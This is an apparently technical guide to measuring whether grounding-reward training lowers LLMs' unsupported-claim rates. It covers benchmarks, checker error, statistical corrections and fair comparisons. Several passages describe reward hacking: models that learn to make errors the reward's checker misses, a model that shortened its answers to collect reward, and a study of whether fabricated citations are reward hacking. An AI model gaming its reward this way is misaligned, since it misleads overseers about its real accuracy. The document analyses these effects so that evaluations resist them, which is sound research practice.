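| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

With search, both models mostly cited real sources, but those sources often didn't support their claims. Part of this gap exists because the judge can read PDFs that the models could not open from their search results. Search also didn't help everywhere, and GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases rose slightly, from 33.5% to 35.6%.

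Fan and colleagues chose this design partly because they distrust tests like FACTS Grounding, in which the model is instructed to use only the supplied text. They think such tests partly measure whether the model follows instructions, so the scores may not cleanly measure its tendency to hallucinate. Training with grounding rewards could teach a model to obey "use only the passages" and change little else. That would still improve a product that always includes the instruction. An experimenter can test whether the effect goes further by running the same questions with and without the instruction.

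HalluHard has a different weakness as a test of training. Each model finds its own sources, so a lower hallucination rate after training could come from better searching. Using fixed passages avoids this problem.

The paper also reports a separate test of 350 short questions, in which models often declined to answer about invented artworks and papers but tended to guess about obscure real ones. A set of unanswerable questions that relies on made-up names will therefore probably make a model look more cautious than it is.

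### Overlap between training and test data

If grounding training uses questions like those in the test, the trained model gets practice that the base model doesn't, and any benefit from that practice looks like an effect of the reward. Many grounding studies are open to this problem because they train on questions from ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5 and then test on the same three datasets. Using separate training and test questions prevents a model from memorising the answers, but the model can still learn the datasets' conventions, such as how long an ELI5 answer should be or that QAMPARI answers are lists.

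In 2025, Jin and colleagues introduced Search-R1, a method for training models to search. They trained on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and tested on both datasets and five others. Tan and colleagues built their CTRL-RAG training data from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and also tested on both. Their results on PRGB, which they did not train on, are better evidence that the effect carries over to other datasets. On PRGB, models trained with their reward beat their counterparts by more than three points in every comparison.

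Datasets with different names can also overlap. ASQA's questions come from Natural Questions through an earlier collection of ambiguous questions, and ClapNQ's come directly from Natural Questions. Katsis and colleagues used ClapNQ questions to start MTRAG's Wikipedia conversations. A model trained on Natural Questions may therefore have already seen some of the material in these three test sets, even though they appear to be independent of its training data.

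Overlap with pretraining data is less of a problem for this comparison. Jacovi and colleagues accept that models' pretraining data may have included the FACTS documents, but argue that the requests are new and that all leading models have had similar exposure to the documents. The second argument is stronger for a base model and its trained version, because they share the same pretraining. But pretraining can still hide a difference between them. If both models learned a document's contents during pretraining, both can give supported answers while making little use of the document itself.

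The best safeguard is to keep at least one whole dataset out of training, ideally one with a different source of passages as well as different questions. The experimenter should also search the training data for near-copies of test questions and for passages from the same documents, and should report results on familiar and unfamiliar datasets in separate columns. If training on ELI5 lowers the unsupported-claim rate by eight points on ELI5 but by two points on ExpertQA, the two-point drop is a better guide to what users in a new field will see. For a stricter test, the experimenter can write new questions about documents published after the model's training data ends, which also prevents the model from answering from memory.

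### Matching test sets to purposes

No single question set tests everything, so a reasonable minimum for testing one grounding reward is two sets. The first has questions that require long answers and were not used in training, and both models receive the same passages. The second has altered passages.

| Purpose | Test set | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a checker before use | RAGTruth | Labels cover only the original models' answers |
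| Counting unsupported claims in explanations | ELI5 | Common in grounding training data |
| Testing transfer to specialist fields | ExpertQA | New answers need expert labels |
| Checking citations in short factual answers | ASQA, QAMPARI | Common in training data; QAMPARI answers are only lists |
| Checking every claim against one passage, including gaps | ClapNQ | Questions come from Natural Questions |
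| Testing conversations | MTRAG | Earlier answers in the history are already corrected |
| Separating the text from the model's memory | PRGB, FaithEval | Extra unsupported claims can go uncounted |
| Testing long answers about a full document | FACTS Grounding | Whole-answer score depends on length |
| Testing whether search leads to correct answers | FACTS Search | Does not measure support |
| Testing cited claims in difficult fields | HalluHard | Each model finds its own sources |

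## Scoring whether claims are supported

After both models answer the test questions, the experimenter splits each answer into claims, pairs each claim with passages, decides whether the passages support it, and combines the decisions into a rate. Choices at every step can change the rate even if the answers stay the same, so both models' answers must go through the same procedure. The comparison can still mislead, because a checker may miss more errors in one model's answers than in the other's.

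### Splitting answers and choosing the evidence

Suppose a model writes, "Domestic goats descend from the bezoar ibex of western Asia, and herders first tamed them about 10,000 years ago," and a retrieved passage supports everything except the date. If we score whole sentences, 100% of this answer is unsupported. Splitting it into two claims gives 50%, and counting the ibex's location as a third claim gives 33%. A model can therefore lower its sentence-level rate by learning to write shorter sentences while making the same claims.

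A language model usually splits the answer into claims. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that this can change the meaning of a claim as well as the number of claims, but a good splitter rarely changes the meaning. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the authors checked 410 claims split from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer and 13 made no sense on their own. A checker may reject a claim like "Herders first tamed them" only because nothing shows what "them" means, so the splitter should replace such pronouns with names.

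To measure the unsupported-claim rate, the experimenter should compare each claim with all the passages the model received. Many small checkers can't read that much text at once, so they split it into chunks, score the claim against each chunk and keep the highest score. A claim that depends on two chunks can then fail even if the passages together support it. For example, a claim about George Harrison's age when his album came out can fail if his birth date is in one chunk and the release date is in another.

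Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, measured the effect of splitting documents by running one checker on whole documents and then on chunks of 500 tokens. On documents long enough to need splitting, the checker accepted claims 6% less often when given only chunks. Where splitting separated words that the claim shared with the document, more than 10% of verdicts changed to "unsupported" on 8 of 11 datasets, while changes in the other direction stayed below 5%. Splitting therefore favours a model that takes each sentence from a single place over one that combines passages.

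Combining judgments of individual claims into a score for each summary can magnify a checker's mistakes. On one set of dialogue summaries, Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4 Turbo underestimated systems' claim-level error rates by up to 12.9 percentage points. It underestimated the share of summaries with at least one unsupported claim by up to 29.8 points.

### Citation recall and precision

When answers contain citations, experimenters often report the two scores that Gao and colleagues defined for ALCE. An entailment model makes the underlying decisions.

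Citation recall is the share of sentences whose cited passages together fully support them. A sentence with no citation scores 0. Citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant and belong to a fully supported sentence. A citation is irrelevant if its passage doesn't support the sentence alone and the sentence's other citations support the sentence without it.

Take a three-sentence answer about goats, with passage 3 covering only goats' milk:

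| Sentence | Cites | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Domestic goats descend from the bezoar ibex." | 1, 3 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| "Herders first tamed them about 10,000 years ago." | 1, 3 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| "Goats were among the earliest domesticated animals." | none | 0 | – |

Recall is 1/3 and precision is 1/4. However, the retrieved passages support two of the three sentences, because passage 1 also supports the uncited sentence. If training taught the model to cite passage 1 there, recall would double to 2/3, but the answer would still contain the same unsupported claim. Citation recall therefore can't replace the unsupported-claim rate, although it does show how easily readers can check an answer.

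Other scorers give partial credit. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) describes a public evaluation that gives 1 for full support and 0.5 for partial support. In the paper's example, one sentence is partly supported by its citation, another is fully supported, and a third has no citation. Precision is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 and recall is (0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.5. Under ALCE's rules, the same answer would score 0.5 and 0.33. Scores from different studies are comparable only if the studies treat partial support the same way.

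### Annotators, small checkers and large-model judges

Human annotators set the standard for judging support, but they make mistakes. In the TREC evaluation, annotators and OpenAI's GPT-4o each labelled 6,742 pairs of a sentence and a cited passage as full, partial or no support. They agreed on 56% of the pairs. The annotators chose "no support" for 35% and GPT-4o for only 18%. The competing systems still ranked similarly under both sets of labels, with a rank correlation above 0.79, where 1 means identical rankings.

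Thakur and colleagues then had an independent annotator review a sample of the disagreements. On pairs that the first annotators had judged from scratch, the reviewer sided with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the first annotator 31%. The first annotators had missed support in the middle or at the end of a passage, or apparently relied on their own knowledge. GPT-4o tended to overlook the ends of sentences and to give partial credit when a passage merely shared the sentence's theme.

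On another set of topics, the annotators saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and their agreement with it rose to 72%. Some of them were probably deferring to it, so annotators in an experiment should not see the checker's label. Human annotation is also by far the most expensive way to score support. The TREC budget covered only 36 topics and the first citation in each sentence.

Small checkers need little enough compute to score every answer in a training run. Zha and colleagues (2023) trained AlignScore on several tasks that involve comparing two texts. Tang and colleagues (2024) trained MiniCheck on unsupported claims that GPT-4 generated. Large-model judges are general models prompted to judge whether the text supports a claim, and they need more compute per decision.

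*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared all of these with human labels on four sets of summaries. It used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported items a checker accepts and the share of unsupported items it catches, so guessing scores 50%.

| Checker | Parameters | Claim by claim | Whole summary |
|---|---|---|---|
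| AlignScore-large | 355 million | 65.2% | 58.3% |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa-L | 355 million | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 7 billion | 71.2% | 73.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | undisclosed | 72.1% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 73.0% | 77.4% |

Splitting raised the scores of the two smallest checkers by more than six points and slightly lowered the score of the 7-billion-parameter one. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding, cited in *CREDENCE* (2026), that the best claim size depends on the checker. The two large models also scored higher on whole summaries, but with a different prompt, so splitting may not explain the gap.

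One of the four sets, FaithBench, contains 75 articles chosen because earlier checkers gave conflicting results for their summaries. No checker exceeded 68.8% on it without human-labelled examples. Tamber and colleagues' method, FaithJudge, reached 84.0% by giving o3-mini nine other summaries of the same article with annotators' notes. It detected 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 clean ones.

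Those figures leave out 84 summaries whose worst fault was a "benign" addition, one that is true but absent from the article. FaithJudge passed 50 of them. The date of goat domestication is this kind of claim, and so were many of the unsupported claims in *AgenticFinBench*. A checker's published accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to how well it measures grounding.

Newer judges have similar problems. Cheng and colleagues tested candidate judges for version 2 of FACTS Grounding against human labels on 320 answers, 68 of them ungrounded. The counts below follow from the precision and recall they report.

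| Judge | Ungrounded answers caught | Grounded answers wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (version 2) | 33 of 68 | 42 of 252 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5 (version 2) | 46 of 68 | 69 of 252 | 71.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (version 1) | 10 of 68 | 3 of 252 | 80.9% |

The old judge has the highest accuracy because it accepts almost everything and most answers are grounded. Accepting all 320 answers would give an accuracy of 78.8%. Anyone choosing a checker needs both error rates, since even checkers with the same balanced accuracy can make different errors. On ExpertQA, Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of supported claims and caught 53% of unsupported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck had the same balanced accuracy with nearly the reverse figures.

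A smaller model is sometimes the better choice. In *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to mark the exact unsupported words in RAGTruth's question-answering responses. GPT-5 found 71.8% of the text that annotators had marked, but only 32.1% of the text it flagged matched their annotations. A 7-billion-parameter detector trained on RAGTruth found only 56.5% of the marked text, but 57.1% of what it flagged matched. Part of its advantage may come from learning those annotators' habits.

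Some apparent false alarms also come from errors in the human labels. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) found that at least 6% of the labels in AggreFact, a summarization benchmark, were wrong, and *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found wrong and ambiguous labels in fact-checking benchmarks.

Reliance on shared wording is the checker error that matters most for grounding rewards. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026), it was the most common error on a collection of general fact-checking datasets, affecting 5.3% of examples. Failure to combine separate pieces of evidence was next, at 4.6%. Godbole and Jia sorted claims by how many of their two-word sequences appeared in the source. For summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the most overlap. An error of this kind is easy to miss when a claim changes "the wild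 bezoar ibex of western Asia" to "eastern Asia". The checkers also wrongly rejected many supported claims that paraphrased the source heavily.

### Correcting for checker error

If a checker's error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true rate from the flagged rate. Let $\theta$ be the true unsupported-claim rate. The checker's sensitivity $s$ is the probability that it flags an unsupported claim, and its false-alarm rate $f$ is the probability that it flags a supported one. The share of claims that it flags, $p$, includes both kinds:

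$$p = \theta s + (1-\theta) f = f + \theta\,(s - f)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p - f}{s - f}$$

or, in words, the flagged rate minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate. The formula works only if the checker flags unsupported claims more often than supported ones. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models used as judges.

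Suppose the checker has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. It flags 12.5% of the base model's claims and 8.75% of the trained model's. The true rates are

$$\frac{0.125-0.05}{0.75} = 10\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.0875-0.05}{0.75} = 5\%$$

Training halved the true rate, but the flagged rate fell by only 30%, because false alarms on supported claims barely changed. With a weaker judge, the measured difference is even smaller. For Gemini 2.5 Flash in the FACTS test, $s - f$ is about 0.49 − 0.17 = 0.32, so a ten-point fall in ungrounded answers would be measured as a fall of about three points.

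A checker understates an improvement if its error rates stay constant. But grounding training can change those rates, so an experimenter can't assume that raw checker scores understate the improvement.

### Why the reward's checker cannot be the test

Suppose training leaves the true rate at 10% but makes the unsupported claims harder to spot, so that sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.50. The checker now flags

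$$0.10 \times 0.50 + 0.90 \times 0.05 = 9.5\%$$

of claims, down from 12.5%. This looks like a 24% reduction, although nothing has improved for readers. Applying the correction with the old sensitivity makes the mistake worse. It gives (0.095 − 0.05)/0.75 = 6%, an apparent fall of 40%.

Using the same checker for the reward and the evaluation tends to lower the checker's sensitivity. An unsupported claim that the checker misses earns as much as a supported one, so training discourages only the errors that the checker catches. For example, a checker might catch 80 of a model's 100 unsupported claims before training. If training eliminates 70 of those 80 and none of the other 20, then 30 unsupported claims remain and the checker catches 10 of them. Its sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 33%, and the 88% drop in claims caught overstates the true drop of 70%. Training may also move the model's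 wording closer to that of the passages, where checkers are weakest.

This argument is based on how the reward works. Few studies have directly measured a checker's sensitivity before and after grounding training, so the size of the effect is uncertain. However, two studies of other comparisons show that error rates often don't carry over from one model to another.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology exam questions, where the true scores were known. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but raw scores from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33.0 points behind. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and the correction multiplied the resulting error.

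Godbole and Jia found the same problem in judging whether claims are supported. They estimated a checker's error rates on one system's RAGTruth responses and used them to correct the other five systems' rates. The correction halved the average error on question-answering responses, from 14.4 to 7.2 percentage points, but made the estimates worse on the other three types of response. For summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the average error grew from 3.9 to 15.3 points.

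The first safeguard is a held-out checker, one that played no part in the reward. Pham and colleagues trained with Bespoke-MiniCheck but measured their main error rate with a separate judge, Gemma-4-31B. Training has not selected directly for errors that the held-out checker misses, but that checker may still miss many of the same errors as the reward's checker, particularly if the two share training data or both rely on wording. On the pairs where GPT-4o and the TREC annotators disagreed, Llama 3.1 405B agreed with GPT-4o far more closely than the independent annotator did, with a chance-adjusted agreement (Cohen's kappa) of 0.60 against 0.29.

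Only human labels can reveal errors that both checkers miss. The experimenter needs them for both models' answers, because labels for the base model alone can't show whether sensitivity fell during training. Godbole and Jia likewise advise researchers to validate the checker on claims from both systems when reporting that one hallucinates less than the other.

### Correcting a large automatic sample with a small human one

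Annotators don't have to label everything. The held-out checker can score every claim, and annotators can label a random sample from each model to measure how far the checker is off. One method for combining the two is prediction-powered inference, which in Fiedler's notation takes roughly this form:

$$\hat\theta = h + \lambda\,(p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $h$ is the share of claims in the sample that annotators find unsupported, $p_{\text{sample}}$ is the share that the checker flags in the same sample, and $p_{\text{all}}$ is the share it flags across all the claims. The estimate starts from the human labels, and the second term adjusts it when the checker flags a higher or lower share of claims in the sample than in the full set. The weight $\lambda$ controls the size of this adjustment. It is 1 in the simplest version, and the PPI++ variant uses the value that gives the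 most precise estimate.

In this hypothetical example, the checker scores 10,000 claims from each model and annotators label 500 of each:

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged among all 10,000 claims | 12.5% | 9.5% |
| Flagged among the 500 sampled claims | 12.0% | 9.8% |
| Unsupported in the sample, according to annotators | 9.8% | 10.2% |
| Corrected rate, with $\lambda = 1$ | 10.3% | 9.9% |

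The checker alone shows a fall of 3.0 percentage points. After correction it is 0.4 points, which is well within the margin of error.

The checker makes the estimate more precise. If 10% of claims are truly unsupported, 500 human labels alone give a 95% margin of about ±2.6 points. Adding a checker with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 narrows this to about ±1.9 points, as if annotators had labelled roughly 930 claims. If the checker's sensitivity is only 0.50 for the trained model, that model's margin is about ±2.3 points, and the margin on the difference between the models is about ±3.0. A test of this size could detect a fall from 10% to 5%, but it could easily miss a fall to 8%. These figures treat claims as independent, but errors cluster within answers, so the real margins will be wider.

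The alternative is to estimate the checker's sensitivity and false-alarm rate separately for each model and use the earlier formula. Lee and colleagues favour this approach because it still works when the labelled sample and the full set contain different proportions of errors, while prediction-powered inference can be biased in that case. Their argument assumes that the checker's error rates stay fixed because its verdict depends only on whether the claim is supported. Grounding training threatens that assumption, but less so if experimenters label claims from both models instead of reusing the base model's error rates.

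Estimating sensitivity takes many labels, though, because it depends only on the unsupported claims. If 50 of 500 sampled claims are unsupported, a sensitivity estimate of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. If training reduces the unsupported claims to 25, the margin grows to about 16 points. For this reason, Godbole and Jia advise against estimating error rates on the system with the fewest errors. In Fiedler's tests, PPI++ with separate labels for each model was the most dependable method overall.

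Whichever formula they use, experimenters should draw the sample at random from each model's own claims and include claims that the checker accepted, because labelling only flagged claims reveals false alarms but no missed errors. Annotators should not know which model wrote a claim, and a second annotator should label at least some of the same claims to show how consistent the labels are.

Fiedler also recommends reporting sensitivity and false alarms for each model, with confidence intervals, because no formula can correct for a very poor judge. In the biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead of Qwen, but its estimate of 14.9 points was three times the true gap, and the 95% interval, from 5.9 to 23.7 points, excluded the true value. When a checker can barely distinguish supported claims from unsupported ones, it is safer to rely on the human labels and accept a wider margin of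 error.

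## Setting up a fair comparison

Training a model with a grounding reward also gives it practice at the task, exposes it to more questions and passages, and can change the style and length of its answers regardless of which behaviour is rewarded. If the trained model has a lower unsupported-claim rate than the base model, the cause could be the grounding reward or any of these other effects. To tell them apart, the experimenter needs several models that differ in one respect at a time.

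### Five models

Every trained model in this table starts from the same base model and trains on the same questions and passages.

| Model | Compare with | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | The starting rate |
| Base model told to "use only the passages" | Base model | What an instruction achieves without training |
| Supervised training on example answers | Base model | What practice on the task achieves |
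| Reinforcement learning with a quality-only reward | Base model | What reinforcement learning changes with no explicit reward for support |
| Reinforcement learning with the quality reward plus the grounding reward | Quality-only model | What the grounding reward adds |

The test of the grounding reward is to compare a model trained with it to a model trained the same way without it. Comparing the rewarded model with the base model instead would attribute the effects of everything else that changed during training to the reward.

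If the instruction alone lowers the hallucination rate as much as training does, the developer can skip the training. The trained models should also answer with and without the instruction.

The result of supervised training depends on where the example answers come from. Ordinary good answers teach the task and its format. If a checker picked the best-supported of several sampled answers, the examples also carry a grounding signal, and the comparison with reinforcement learning shows whether that method, which takes more compute, adds anything.

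Chen and colleagues trained most of these models, but not the prompt-only one. Their models, however, answered from memory. The table shows the share of claims in long answers that were scored as incorrect.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 66.2% |
| Supervised, on the most factual of eight samples | 60.9% | 63.8% |
| DPO, on pairs with a large gap in factuality | 53.4% | 58.7% |
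| Reinforcement learning, quality-only reward | 65.4% | 68.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, share of correct claims | 40.6% | 46.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, all-or-nothing factuality reward | 37.5% | 37.7% |

Practice on the task and reinforcement learning alone can't explain the large falls in hallucination, because supervised training barely helped and the quality-only reward made both models hallucinate more. The 8B model trained with the all-or-nothing reward had a hallucination rate 24.4 points lower than the base model and 27.9 points lower than the quality-only model.

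Some of the larger figure, 27.9 points, may come from removing the pressure to elaborate, because Chen and colleagues replaced the quality reward with a factuality reward instead of using both. Their quality judge favoured detail over accuracy. When they corrected a factual error in one answer, its score rose by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

### What to hold equal

All five models should answer the same questions with the same prompt layout and decoding settings, apart from the one added instruction. Small differences in format can reverse a result. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of training Qwen3-8B to search. One of them, Search-R1, came first when the search commands used a format Qwen3 already knew, matching the reference answer 49.5% of the time, but came last with a different format, at 42.4%.

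The training passages need the same care. Zhao and colleagues found that a widely used 2018 copy of Wikipedia lacked supporting documents for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions. During training, the Search-R1 model still answered 1,697 of those questions correctly at least once, so the reward sometimes reinforced remembering or guessing. Adding the missing documents raised scores by two to six points, more than the differences between training methods. In a grounding experiment, gaps like these could exaggerate the grounding reward's benefit, because a reward for answer quality alone would reinforce answers from memory that the passages don't support.

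The best definition of equal compute is equal numbers of training steps and sampled answers. Matching hours of computer time would give extra steps to whichever reward is faster to calculate, and Chen and colleagues' all-or-nothing reward ran two to four times as fast as one that checks claims separately. The KL penalty should also be the same across runs. When Chen and colleagues set it too low, the model got its reward by writing very short answers.

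Each training recipe also needs several runs with different random seeds, because enlarging the test set doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. If runs of the same recipe have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the difference between single runs of two recipes has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points from chance alone. With three runs of each recipe, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages falls to about 0.8 points.

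The experimenter must decide in advance when to stop training and which checkpoint (saved version of the model) to test. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, performance usually peaked in the first half of training and then declined. Someone who tests the grounding model at its best checkpoint and the quality-only model at its last could therefore find a benefit that doesn't exist. A fair rule is to choose every model's checkpoint using the same metric on separate validation questions.

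Chen and colleagues stopped training when a checkpoint's score fell more than 10% on any test of general ability. However, one of the models they reported scored 23% below the base model on one such test, so a stopping rule alone doesn't determine which checkpoint to report.

### When the model does its own searching

A model that runs its own searches can lower its unsupported-claim rate by searching better, without changing what it writes. Suppose training leads it to search for "goat domestication date" as well as "goat ancestors", and the extra search finds a passage with the date. The claim that herders first tamed goats about 10,000 years ago is now supported, although the model wrote the same sentence before training. The effect could be large, since *CoSearch* (2026) found that ideal retrieval would raise search agents' answer scores by up to 26.8%.

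Training can also make searching worse. Zhao and colleagues had the untrained model write the next query at each step of their trained agents' searches. Its queries found more of the supporting documents than the queries of three of the four trained agents, but the fourth agent beat the untrained model by almost ten points.

One way to make the comparison fair is to give every model the same passages. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents trained from it. They turned off the agents' searching and gave all four models the same prompt and the same five passages for each question. This isolates how the models use passages, but it doesn't measure how well each complete system works, including its search.

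A two-by-two test measures both. The experimenter saves the passages that the old and new systems retrieve for each question, then has both writers answer from both sets. All four combinations should use the same layout and the same number of passages, and the scorer should check each answer against the passages its writer received. These unsupported-claim rates are hypothetical:

| | Old passages | New passages |
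|---|---|---|
| **Old writer** | 10% | 8% |
| **New writer** | 7% | 6% |

With the old passages, the new writer lowers the rate by three points, which is the writing effect. With the old writer, the new passages lower it by two, which is the retrieval effect. Together they lower it by four points, not five, because some of the claims that the new writer would drop are ones that the new passages support. The interaction is the difference between the two writing effects:

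$$(6 - 8) - (7 - 10) = +1$$

The total change is then −3 − 2 + 1 = −4 points. A developer who compared only the old system with the new one would credit all four points to better writing, but the new writer accounts for at most three points, or two if the new passages are already in place.

*s3* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports Search-R1 results for three of the four combinations, averaged over six datasets. It measures whether answers were correct, but not whether passages supported them.

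| Writer | Passages | Judged correct | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary search | 48.5% | 13.9% |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | Found by Search-R1 | 54.0% | 17.3% |
| Search-R1 | Found by Search-R1 | 52.7% | 43.6% |

By the first measure, better passages raised the score by 5.5 points and using the trained writer lowered it by 1.3. By exact match, using the trained writer raised the score by 26.3 points, mainly because exact match rejects a full sentence even when it contains the right answer. Search-R1 trained on exact match, so much of its apparent gain comes from answer format. There are no results for the trained writer on ordinary passages, so the interaction between better passages and the trained writer can't be calculated.

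*QAgent* (2025) likewise passes a trained agent's documents to untrained writers. Anyone running the full test should also check that the new writer performs about as well with its saved passages as when searching live. If it doesn't, the unfamiliar layout may be affecting its writing.

### Calculating the margin of error

Claims from one answer share a question and a set of passages, and often contain the same mistake, so ten claims from one answer carry less information than ten from separate answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

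The remedy is to resample whole questions, a method called the cluster bootstrap:

1. From the test questions, draw a new set of the same size at random, allowing repeats.
2. For each question drawn, keep all the claims from both models.
3. Calculate each model's pooled unsupported-claim rate and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat about 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences gives the confidence interval.

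If several questions come from one conversation or document, the experimenter should resample the conversation or document instead.

Keeping both models' answers together in step 2 pairs the comparison. Questions that lead one model to add unsupported detail often do the same to the other, and subtracting removes much of this shared variation. If each model's question-level results have variance $\sigma^2$ and the correlation between the models is $r$, the variance of the average difference over $n$ questions is

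$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-r)}{n}$$

A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance, which is worth as much as doubling the number of questions.

The remaining noise comes partly from the choice of questions and partly from randomness in the answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that randomness in the answers is usually the larger source in paired comparisons, so averaging several answers to each question can help a lot. In one of Miller's hypothetical examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question from each model instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

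Miller advises against reducing this noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in generation. A model that invents a date in 60% of its answers to a question might do so every time at temperature zero. Lowering the temperature therefore changes the behaviour under study and can make results vary more between questions.

A useful check on the whole procedure is to compare two sets of answers from the same model, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does. The true difference is zero, so if the 95% confidence intervals exclude zero in much more than 5% of these comparisons, they are too narrow.

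### How many questions

Suppose the experimenter wants to detect a fall in the unsupported-claim rate from 10% to 7%, the writing effect in the two-by-two example. With a 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size), the number of independent claims needed from each model is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[0.10(0.90) + 0.07(0.93)\big]}{(0.10 - 0.07)^2} \approx 1{,}350$$

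Claims from the same question are not independent, so the experimenter multiplies the required number of claims by the design effect, $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of claims per question and $\rho$ is the correlation between claims from the same question. With four claims per question and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9. The test therefore needs about 2,570 claims from each model, or about 640 questions. A correlation of 0.5 between the models' question-level results would reduce the number of questions to about 320.

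Detecting smaller effects takes far more data. Detecting a fall from 10% to 8.5% takes about 2,800 questions, before any reduction from pairing. Detecting the one-point interaction in the two-by-two example would take about 22,000 independent claims in each of the four combinations, so most experiments can only roughly estimate an interaction.

These figures also hold only if the labels are perfect. With the checker from the previous section, which catches 80% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5% of supported ones, the flagged rate would fall only from 12.5% to 10.25%. Detecting that drop takes about 1,480 questions instead of 640. Refusals raise the required number further because they contribute no claims.

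A non-significant result should be reported with the smallest effect the experiment could have detected. Khan and Bhuyan compared the agents with their base model using a difference-in-differences on citations. With roughly 500 questions per dataset, they could detect changes of about seven points, so their finding of little change rules out a large effect but not one of two or three points.

### Testing several differences

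With five models, four outcomes and several datasets, some differences will look significant by luck. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 64%.

The best protection against false positives is to choose one primary test before seeing any results. Here, that test compares the unsupported-claim rates of the grounding model and the quality-only model on one held-out dataset. For the remaining comparisons, the Holm method keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with $0.05/m$, the second with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

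For example, suppose comparing the grounding model with each of the other four gives p-values of 0.004, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20. The first passes because it is below 0.0125. The second is above 0.0167, so it and the remaining two fail, although 0.02 and 0.03 would have passed an uncorrected test. To keep 80% power at the 0.0125 threshold, the experimenter would need about 910 questions instead of 640.

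The correction must cover every comparison made, including those left out of the final report. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies the correction to every pair of models by default. It also offers the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. This method suits a broad search for effects worth testing again.

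### Separating inability from incentive

A model may make an unsupported claim because it can't find a source, or because its training rewarded answers that look well sourced. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, designed a study to tell these explanations apart and registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting any answers. The models cited legal, academic and medical sources from memory, without retrieval, and a separate judge later searched for those sources.

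The 900 questions fell into three equal groups: those with well-known sources, those with real but obscure sources, and those with no real source. A model is unlikely to remember an obscure source, so it can't supply a correct citation for either of the last two groups. Naboulsi argues that if the model fabricates citations only because it can't supply correct ones, it should behave similarly on both groups. If rewards cause the fabrication, the groups should differ, and Naboulsi predicted that training would raise fabrication most on questions with obscure sources.

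Twelve models answered every question under four prompts. They came from three model families, each with a pretrained-only version and one version from each of three later training stages. The table shows the share of all twelve models' answers that contained at least one fabricated citation.

| Sources | Question alone | Asked for two citations | Told to admit uncertainty | Asked for a long answer |
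|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 16.2% | 44.9% | 11.4% | 13.8% |
| Obscure | 29.4% | 50.9% | 8.2% | 30.3% |
| Nonexistent | 55.0% | 60.8% | 13.9% | 68.1% |

On questions with obscure sources, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 4.8% for the pretrained models to 56.7% for the final ones. The rate did not rise significantly faster than on questions with well-known sources, so the main prediction failed. Most of the increase came with supervised training, before any preference or reinforcement learning. The pretrained models rarely cited anything, so their low rates don't show that their citations were reliable.

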